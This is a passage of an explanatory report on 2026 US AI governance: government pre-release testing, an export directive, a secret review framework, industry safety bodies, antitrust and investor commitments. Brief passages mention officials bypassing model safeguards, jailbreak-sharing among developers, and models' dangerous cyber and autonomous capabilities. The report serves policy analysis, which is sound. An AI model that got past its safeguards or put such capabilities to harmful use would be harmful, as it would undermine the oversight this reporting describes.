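The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order rules out any requirement for a licence, preclearance or permit. So on paper, a developer could refuse the review, or take part and release the model regardless of what the government found.

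### The export directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could stop a release by other means. Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the government directed it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the rationale but complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

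Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on foreign access on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns. It had still not explained those concerns to Anthropic (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

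Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI throughout this period. If officials knew about the weak safeguards before 9 June, they had no power under the agreement to hold the models back. If they found out afterwards, either pre-release testing failed to detect the problem or nobody had looked for it. In both cases, the government withdrew products that customers were already using, which is more disruptive than delaying a launch.

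### The framework of August 2026

The June order gave officials until 1 August to write the detailed rules for the review. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline. It would not disclose the rules, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, people familiar with the plans told Semafor.

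The framework's text was still secret when CBS published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the first 132 pages of records arrived that month with nearly everything of interest redacted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused to release the framework on 30 October, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. There has been no public sign of a release since.

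The refusal did reveal something, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list, which covers 60 pages:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites on the question of its legal authority
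- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government derived the names of those partners from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the administration now decides, without any basis in law, which developers may launch a model and which customers may use it. The list of partners supports the claim about customers, at least for the period before general release, but contains no evidence that officials have formally approved or refused a release under the framework.

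The letters also make companies' actions hard to interpret. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI picked those testers on its own or from names the government had cleared.

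The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn what the agency worries about. But it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, who can take part, or what happens when a company disagrees with the result.

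The secrecy also favours companies that are already involved. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, were largely left out of the preview. A startup that expects to reach the frontier next year can't find out what the threshold is, so it can't plan for a review or decide sensibly whether to volunteer for one. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders will not learn the evaluation criteria or the identity of the trusted partners. Protect Democracy makes much the same complaint, although it is suing the administration over its use of power and Cato usually opposes regulation.

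### How voluntary the testing is

The government that asks to test a model is also a large potential customer for it and controls where the developer can export it. A developer deciding whether to refuse a test therefore also has to consider its government sales and its exports.

Anthropic's experience gives other companies a reason to be careful. Zafar notes that the Pentagon had flagged the company as a supply chain risk before the export restrictions began. Allen says the administration has retaliated against AI companies for refusing to allow certain uses of their technology. This does not prove that the 12 June directive was a punishment, and the reported problem with the safeguards would be a legitimate reason for it. But because officials did not explain their reasons, other developers cannot rule out retaliation.

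The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the June order is voluntary in form but has mandatory implications. The Next Web says the classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and 30-day preview together form a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

Some evidence suggests that companies take part willingly. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, almost two years before the export directive, so fear of it can't explain why they started. Companies also benefit from testing, as OpenAI did when CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. There is no public case of the government penalising a developer for declining a test. Without such a case, or one in which a developer refused and faced no consequences, it is unclear how much choice companies have. The agreements are formally voluntary, but a company that wants federal contracts and foreign customers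 is probably less free to refuse than that implies.

A licensing law would be stricter on paper but could protect developers better in some respects, because legislators could require published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic had no such process to rely on in June, when two of its main products were offline for more than two weeks.

The testers' independence has become less certain too. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story that PBS carried as *AP sources* (2026), that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House wants American companies to stay ahead of China and has political disputes with some of them, so it has reasons to prefer some test results over others. Nobody has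 shown that this has changed a result, but outsiders would have difficulty noticing while public reports are on hold.

### The cryptography disclosures

In the second half of 2026, the most serious known findings came from the companies' own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and a software update to the same system can't remove them.

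The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been far more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk. The later findings concern cryptography that people depend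 on now, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

The government's first public warnings conflicted. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements after the warnings had unsettled markets for a week.

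This was a demanding test of voluntary cooperation, and in some ways it went well. Two competitors promptly reported dangerous findings and kept them from spreading. The public can also follow the main advice, to move to post-quantum cryptography, without knowing the details. NIST chose these newer standards to withstand attacks by quantum computers. They use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

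However, the process depended on the companies choosing to disclose what they found. NIST's account of the testing agreements mentions information-sharing, but no duty to report what a company discovers in its own tests. Outsiders also cannot check the reassurance, because the companies have not named the affected algorithms. A bank with thousands of systems to replace could use those names to decide which to replace first.

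Secrecy can only delay others from finding the weaknesses. Two laboratories found them separately, so a third could too, and the companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Hospitals, banks and public offices with older equipment will probably take longer and will remain exposed until they finish.

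## Industry bodies that write and share safety practices

Anthropic and OpenAI responded jointly to the cryptography findings, although they compete for the same customers. Frontier developers also cooperate on safety through a permanent organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

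The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit with the US tax status of a business association. Its members' fees fund it, and it does not lobby, according to its *Our mission* statement. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its operating revenue as $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, which is very little for companies the size of its members.

To join the Forum, a company has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. For membership, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer somewhat less than a year behind the leaders could qualify. In May 2026 the Forum still had only six members. They did not include xAI or Nvidia, which both signed the White House Accord, or any European or Chinese developer.

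Each member company of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its board. The six board members listed in the annual report all come from these companies, and four have jobs in policy or public affairs. The Forum's *Our purpose*, published at the launch, described the founders' plan for an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but the annual report doesn't list one.

### From a working group to a published practice

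Biosafety experts from the Forum's six competing companies meet regularly with outside experts to discuss how someone might misuse a model to cause biological harm, how to test for that, and which safeguards would help. The Forum writes up the results as short issue briefs. The meetings contributed to three briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. One sorted the available tests into types, another proposed which results to publish and which to share only within trusted groups, and the last described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards.

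On some subjects, the Frontier Model Forum follows a brief with a longer technical report on how to apply the practice, and the report can follow within months. The Forum's *Publications* lists a brief on thresholds for safety frameworks from 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit at which companies' frameworks were due, and a technical report on the same subject from that June. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 briefs and five technical reports, including one on third-party assessments.

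The texts also reach governments. The Forum comments on NIST's drafts and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. This gives its members a respectable way to put a shared position to legislators, though it is not necessarily lobbying.

Many of these documents describe what member companies already do or agree on. This makes them realistic, and a smaller developer can learn a lot from them for free. It probably also limits how demanding they can be, since a group of six that works by consensus can't easily go further than its most reluctant member. Members don't have to follow the briefs. Forum members have tended to score higher than other companies on keeping the 2023 White House commitments, but this may be because careful companies were more likely to join.

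The Forum also helps fund outside research. In late 2023, its founding members and several philanthropists set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund, which made 12 grants in its first round and 11 in its second. One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity group, develop a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Other developers, regulators and academics can also use the test.

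### What one brief asks of a company

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments about risks, usually before anything has gone wrong.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an order requires it.
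- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, which the developer's own technical, legal and security staff mostly do.

The practical advice for companies is mainly about responding to incidents. A company should decide in advance who will handle an incident, write playbooks for them, rehearse how a problem gets to senior staff, and know which outside lawyers, forensic specialists and government agencies it would call. The Forum suggests combining automated monitoring with manual review, and building on the teams that already deal with ordinary security breaches.

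Much of the rest is advice for the people who write reporting rules. The Forum wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm and written with help from the companies that will have to report. It also wants deadlines that leave time for analysis. It argues that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report, because companies that fear a penalty will share less.

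These points are reasonable, but they would also suit a company that wanted to report as little as possible. The brief contains no deadline in hours or days, no severity scale, and no worked example of an incident that a developer should report, so two developers could both follow it and make opposite decisions about the same event.

In May, OpenAI's engineers noticed traffic that nobody understood until two months later. At the time it would have looked at most like a warning sign, and the Forum thinks companies should share warning signs through voluntary channels. Other developers would have heard about it only if OpenAI had chosen to tell them. A strict reporting law might not have helped much either, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't recognised. The advice on manual review and escalation could have made more difference, if someone had followed up the traffic when engineers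 first saw it.

The Forum points to aviation and nuclear power as industries with relevant experience. Aviation supports part of its case. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence, and the regulator usually waives the penalty if they broke a rule by accident. But NASA runs this voluntary system, not the airlines, and it works alongside strict reporting duties, such as an airline's duty to notify federal investigators of an accident. Frontier developers mostly don't have such duties.

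### Sharing warnings between rivals

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange sensitive safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits it to three subjects:

- **Flaws:** ways to get past a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its rules) or tampering with its training data.
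- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who may be responsible and how they work.
- **Dangerous capabilities:** signs that a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, or could act on its own in harmful ways.

Only member companies receive the information, and they may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. If Google shared a jailbreak that also works on Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic could use it to test Claude, to detect people trying the jailbreak, or to generate training examples that teach Claude to refuse. Google would be helping a competitor improve its product, but it would have a reason to do so if it expected similar warnings from Anthropic.

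As in the repeated game between developers A and B, six companies that deal with one another continually can notice when one of them takes warnings and never gives any. This would be much harder in a group of sixty, which is a decent argument for keeping the membership small at first. But a small membership disadvantages everyone outside the group. Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers, and a startup with its own model will not hear about them through this channel.

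The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared information on all three subjects, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned a trial with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

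The update doesn't include the number of warnings, the companies that sent them, or any example of a flaw fixed as a result. Three months later, the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but again gave no example. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside review of developers, had already found that details of how the agreement was used were unclear. The Forum has a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but no similar reason to withhold the number of warnings or the average time members took to act on them.

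### Bodies with a wider membership

The Partnership on AI is older than the Forum and has a much broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its hundred or so partners now include universities, charities and news organisations. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large AI models safely. The guidance varies with how capable a model is and how the developer releases it, so a company that lets anyone download its model gets different advice from one that keeps control of it.

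People from outside the industry can raise subjects that a group of developers might prefer to avoid, such as surveillance or the treatment of workers who label training data, but they can't make a company act. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership in 2020 because it had seen no sign that membership was changing the companies' behaviour. The companies may also be less open in a group of a hundred organisations, some of which campaign against them, and the Forum's kind of sharing would be very hard there.

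NIST runs its own consortium, which began in February 2024 with more than 200 members. The Forum joined at the start, alongside developers, startups, universities and civil society groups. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise in areas such as testing and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. NIST decides what to publish, so a company that objects has to persuade NIST officials.

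A company-funded body might change direction, but one hosted by a government can do so because of an election. Wired reported that in March 2025, after the US administration changed, NIST sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added an aim of reducing "ideological bias".

NIST's best-known work in this area is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 after 18 months of development and comments from more than 240 organisations. It groups an organisation's work under four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means working out where and how a system could cause harm, "measure" means testing for that harm, and "manage" means acting on the results. A supplement from July 2024 lists 12 risks of generative AI and more than 200 suggested actions.

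The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, so it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to follow it. It still has some legal effect. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the supplement.

The British government is trying a similar route from common practice to formal rules. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform technical standards. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements, but its three years of testing models should at least let it judge what companies tell it.

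### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Formal standards come from committees in which national delegations vote, and usually take several years to develop. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main one for managing AI. An organisation that adopts it has to write an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any of them if it explains why.

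An organisation that wants a certificate hires an outside certifier. The certifier first reads the documents, then interviews staff and looks at records to see whether the organisation does what it has written down. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

Suppose a developer's policy is to test every model for hacking ability before release. The certifier can check that the tests took place, that someone with authority reviewed the results, and that the company followed up any problems. It doesn't rerun the tests or decide how much hacking ability is too much, so a company with easy tests could pass if it kept excellent records.

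So the certificate is evidence of an orderly management process, not of a safe model. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and still had to report Claude's four break-ins in 2026. That process may have helped Anthropic find and disclose them, but a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as proof that they couldn't happen.

A company can get a certificate for just one division or a few products, and a buyer who sees the logo may not notice that the certificate doesn't cover the model they want. A certificate is still useful to a startup selling to hospitals or banks, because it addresses many of a cautious buyer's questions at once.

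### Where antitrust law sets limits

All these bodies bring competitors together to agree on how they will behave, and antitrust law exists to control such agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

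Under US antitrust law, a safety benefit might not justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence.

No court has yet settled how these rules apply to AI safety, so the ratings below are estimates from the general law.

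| What the companies do together | Risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about jailbreaks and attackers | Low | Competition barely suffers, and the antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem |
| Write a voluntary testing standard in an open process | Low to moderate | Buyers benefit from common tests, but members could write the standard to exclude a rival |
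| Refuse to deal with companies or auditors that the group has not approved | Moderate to high | This can look like a boycott |
| Exchange prices, release dates or product plans | High | Each company learns how hard it needs to compete |
| Agree to slow development or delay releases | Very high | Customers get less than competition would give them, and a safety motive may be no defence |

Regulators have some reason to be suspicious of industry bodies, given past cases. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme for developing pollution controls to delay the equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial. In the 1980s, steel companies packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their own supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of its model code. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust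 laws applied.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that possible antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even when the benefits are clear. An article in Lawfare makes the same point and suggests that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption it created for sharing cybersecurity information. Companies also lack up-to-date official advice, because the antitrust agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on new ones.

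### The September lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) describes their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They say that the essay and the replies amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying users across the country. They object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself, or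 to the companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement and that it harmed subscribers. Proving the agreement could be difficult if their main evidence is four executives praising an idea in public. But the theory behind the suit has some merit. If the four companies did agree to hold back better models, customers would lose something that competition would have given them, and the engineers' case suggests that good intentions would be a weak defence.

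Amodei had already written that the government need not take part in talks between companies, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that talks with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited airlines as a precedent.

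The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman is probably right about exchanging warnings and writing standards, since the Forum's members already share warnings and write common practices without a waiver. Amodei is right to worry if the companies start discussing how fast each should move. As the example of developers A and B showed, an effective pact to slow down would also need a penalty for cheating, and rivals who agree to punish whoever moves too quickly would look even more like a cartel.

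Congress has considered a much narrower bill, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Its subjects overlap heavily with those in the Forum's agreement, so it would mostly give legal certainty to sharing that already happens. It would not protect a slowdown. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Claims Journal described the chances of any such proposal passing in 2026 as slim.

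A broader antitrust exemption has little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article says the companies want a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the waiver in Amodei's essay.

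The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected unnamed experts' answers on whether a joint slowdown for safety should get special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently challenge a specific plan. One pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the agencies should not weigh safety against competition because they lack the authority and expertise. One respondent preferred that the government regulate frontier AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

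A review letter seems the best of these options for now. The companies would have to write down exactly what they planned to discuss, and the letter would cover nothing else. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver implies. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, though, and the department is unlikely to approve an outright agreement to slow down. If a slowdown is necessary, a law that applied to every developer would be much safer legally than a pact and would also bind companies that refused to join one.

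### Whether the largest companies write the rules to suit themselves

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was ahead in the race he wanted to slow. A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down. The same suspicion applies to less publicized work on standards. A rule that requires a large safety team and months of documentation would add little to Google's costs, but it could keep a startup out of the market.

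AI companies defend writing their own safety practices by arguing that nobody else knows enough to do it. They run the models, see the attacks on them and know about failed experiments that never get published. An outsider writing a rule on how to detect a stolen model, for example, might require something that doesn't work. This argument has a lot of merit, and it's hard to imagine a useful standard for frontier models that developers had no part in writing.

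However, that justifies consulting the companies, not letting them decide. Outsiders can also do technical work when they have money and access. SecureBio developed its virology test with a grant, and the British institute measured how far Mythos could get through a simulated network attack. The Forum already includes outside experts in its biosafety meetings, and nothing about the subject would prevent it from giving some of them seats on its board.

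Who controls an industry body will matter more if the next one has powers that the Forum lacks. The Information reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are not yet known. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

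Their model is FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a FINRA-style regulator for AI would depend on its design. Two features of FINRA's design matter a great deal. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission also approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Without government involvement, the new authority would have neither feature, and a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models.

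The authority could still improve on the Forum if it published its findings and had a board the companies didn't control. Its plan to certify auditors needs the most care, because three companies that have promised to hire auditors would help decide who counts as one. An auditor that had judged any of them harshly would have reason to worry about its certificate.

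## How investors influence startups and frontier developers

Investors can cut off a company's money, which industry bodies can't do. Venture capital firms, which invest money from pension schemes, university endowments and other large investors, often invest when a startup has only a few staff and its habits are still easy to change. In Stanford eCorner's *What is Responsible Innovation?* (2021), Jon Zieger, a former general counsel of the payments company Stripe, said that founders choose a business model early, then build the company and make promises to investors around it, until the incentives drive the company. Zieger had co-founded Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a non-profit that aimed to write standards and get venture firms to apply them whenever they invest.

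### The 2023 commitments for startups and investors

Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, chaired Responsible Innovation Labs when it began work on AI standards in 2023. Its *Overview* lists Meta's chief ethicist and an Anthropic policy analyst among the people drafting the standards, and OpenAI also contributed. The US Commerce Department gave feedback on its own priorities but did not join the group. A senior department official described voluntary commitments as a possible "bridge to regulation", according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*.

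The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, attended the launch in San Francisco on 14 November 2023. Thirty-five investors had signed the commitments, including General Catalyst, Insight Partners and Lux Capital. By February 2024, more than 100 venture funds and other technology organisations had signed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024).

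Large companies had made their White House pledges that summer, and Raimondo wanted promises from the rest of the industry. Startups also needed more help. An adviser to RIL told Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*, that early-stage companies lack the teams of responsible AI specialists that big companies have. Investors who signed promised to encourage the companies they invest in to adopt RIL's protocol, a how-to guide of about 15 pages. They also promised to consider it in due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying a stake.

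Suppose a startup called Wardnote has twelve employees and sells hospitals a tool that summarises patients' notes. It rents the underlying model from a frontier developer. Going by the account of the protocol in Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, Wardnote might carry out the five commitments like this:

1. Organisational buy-in: Wardnote holds a regular meeting at which engineers, sales staff and a nurse who advises the company can all object to a planned feature.
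2. Transparency: it publishes a statement of what the tool is for and what could go wrong. Each new version also gets a model card, a short document on how to use the model and how it did in safety tests.
3. Forecasting risks and benefits: the staff weigh the time that nurses would save against the ways the tool could fail. It might leave out an allergy, leak a record, or work worse for some groups of patients.
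4. Testing: they run the tool on old notes and count the missing allergies. A nurse has to approve every summary, and hospitals may not use the tool to choose doses.
5. Continuing improvement: they repeat the tests whenever the frontier developer changes the model underneath, and tell customers about the results.

Most of this is sensible and fairly cheap, but none of the five commitments sets an acceptable error rate. If 6 of 1,000 test summaries left out an allergy, Wardnote could launch anyway or spend three months on the problem, and either way it could say it had kept its commitments. Its investors would have to decide whether six was too many. They could do much less about dangers in the rented model, which neither they nor Wardnote can inspect.

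### Where an investor has leverage

An investor has the most influence before it pays. It can ask Wardnote for the test results and refuse to invest until the error rate falls. Lowenstein Sandler expected signatories to look for risk forecasts, detailed testing plans and evidence that somebody in the company oversees its use of AI. Making such demands works badly if three other firms want the same deal and don't make them, because the founders can take their money instead.

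The investor can also put conditions into the contract, such as requiring Wardnote to keep a nurse in charge of approving summaries or to report serious errors to the board within a week. A separate pledge, Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, mentions contract provisions and board oversight as ways for investors to carry out their promises. It lists 21 investors, many of them interested in national security, and covers "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" as well as ordinary cybersecurity. However, it applies only to new investments that a signatory leads, and the startup chooses its own methods.

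A board seat lets an investor see problems that appear after the deal. Directors can question managers and, with enough votes, replace the chief executive. One venture firm rarely has enough shares to control a startup, though several together may hold a majority, as Axios pointed out. Those firms would have to agree that the problem was serious enough to justify a conflict.

An existing investor can also threaten not to invest in the next funding round. Wardnote will probably run out of cash before it makes a profit, and new investors will want to know whether the existing ones are putting in more. A refusal could cause the company to fail. But that would also wipe out the value of the investor's existing stake, so the founders may reasonably doubt that it would refuse over six missing allergies.

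### What became of the commitments, and who objected

The programme had no outside enforcement. RIL's executive director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders and investors would each watch whether the other kept their word, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*. Founders who need money are not well placed to watch investors in this way.

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) is probably still active. The Ford Foundation's *General support to advance responsible innovation* records a $500,000 grant to it for March 2025 to December 2026. RIL held a meeting on AI and work in July 2025 and planned a summit for founders that September. The AI commitments are much less visible. RIL's weekly AI newsletter stopped in March 2024, and its listed resources include a guide to elections and advice on managing a startup's cash, but no report on whether signatories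 kept their AI promises. The Startups and Society Initiative, which merged into RIL, describes the combined group's work as coaching, practical frameworks and community. There is no public sign that the commitments ever changed an investment decision.

Few of the leading investors in generative AI reported responsible technology practices in 2023. A month after the launch, Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) described a survey of the ten largest venture funds in generative AI and two startup accelerators. Three of the twelve mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology. One said that it checked for human rights problems before investing, and one supported its companies on responsible technology. The twelve included General Catalyst and Insight Partners, which had both signed RIL's commitments. The survey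 came too early to show whether the commitments had any effect, and they cover more than human rights. Two years later, investors were still asking for practical guidance, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), which announced new due diligence questions for them.

Other investors had objected to the commitments from the start. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded to the announcement with "Absolutely not." PYMNTS (2023) reported that some AI founders cancelled meetings with firms that had signed because they thought such statements endangered open-source research and would help big companies shape regulation in their favour. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.AI, said that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to do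 so would probably make it less safe.

Howard's first point is a good objection to the word "ensure" in the testing commitment, but a weaker one to counting missing allergies, since Wardnote sells a tool with one purpose. The founders' suspicion had some basis, because OpenAI and Anthropic helped write guidance for companies that might compete with them. But a promise with no penalty would do little to keep anyone out of the market. Taneja replied by defending open source and said that internal governance was different from regulation.

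Venture investors have probably affected AI governance more through politics than through due diligence. One purpose of RIL's project was to prevent regulation that some investors feared would reduce their returns. Andreessen Horowitz opposed regulation more directly. In December 2023 the firm said it would begin donating to members of Congress who shared its views on technology (Axios, *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*, 2023). Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, then became a leading opponent of California's S.B. 1047. Brice called his campaign a "winning crusade" because the governor vetoed the bill (*A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, 2024).

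### Shareholder votes at the largest companies

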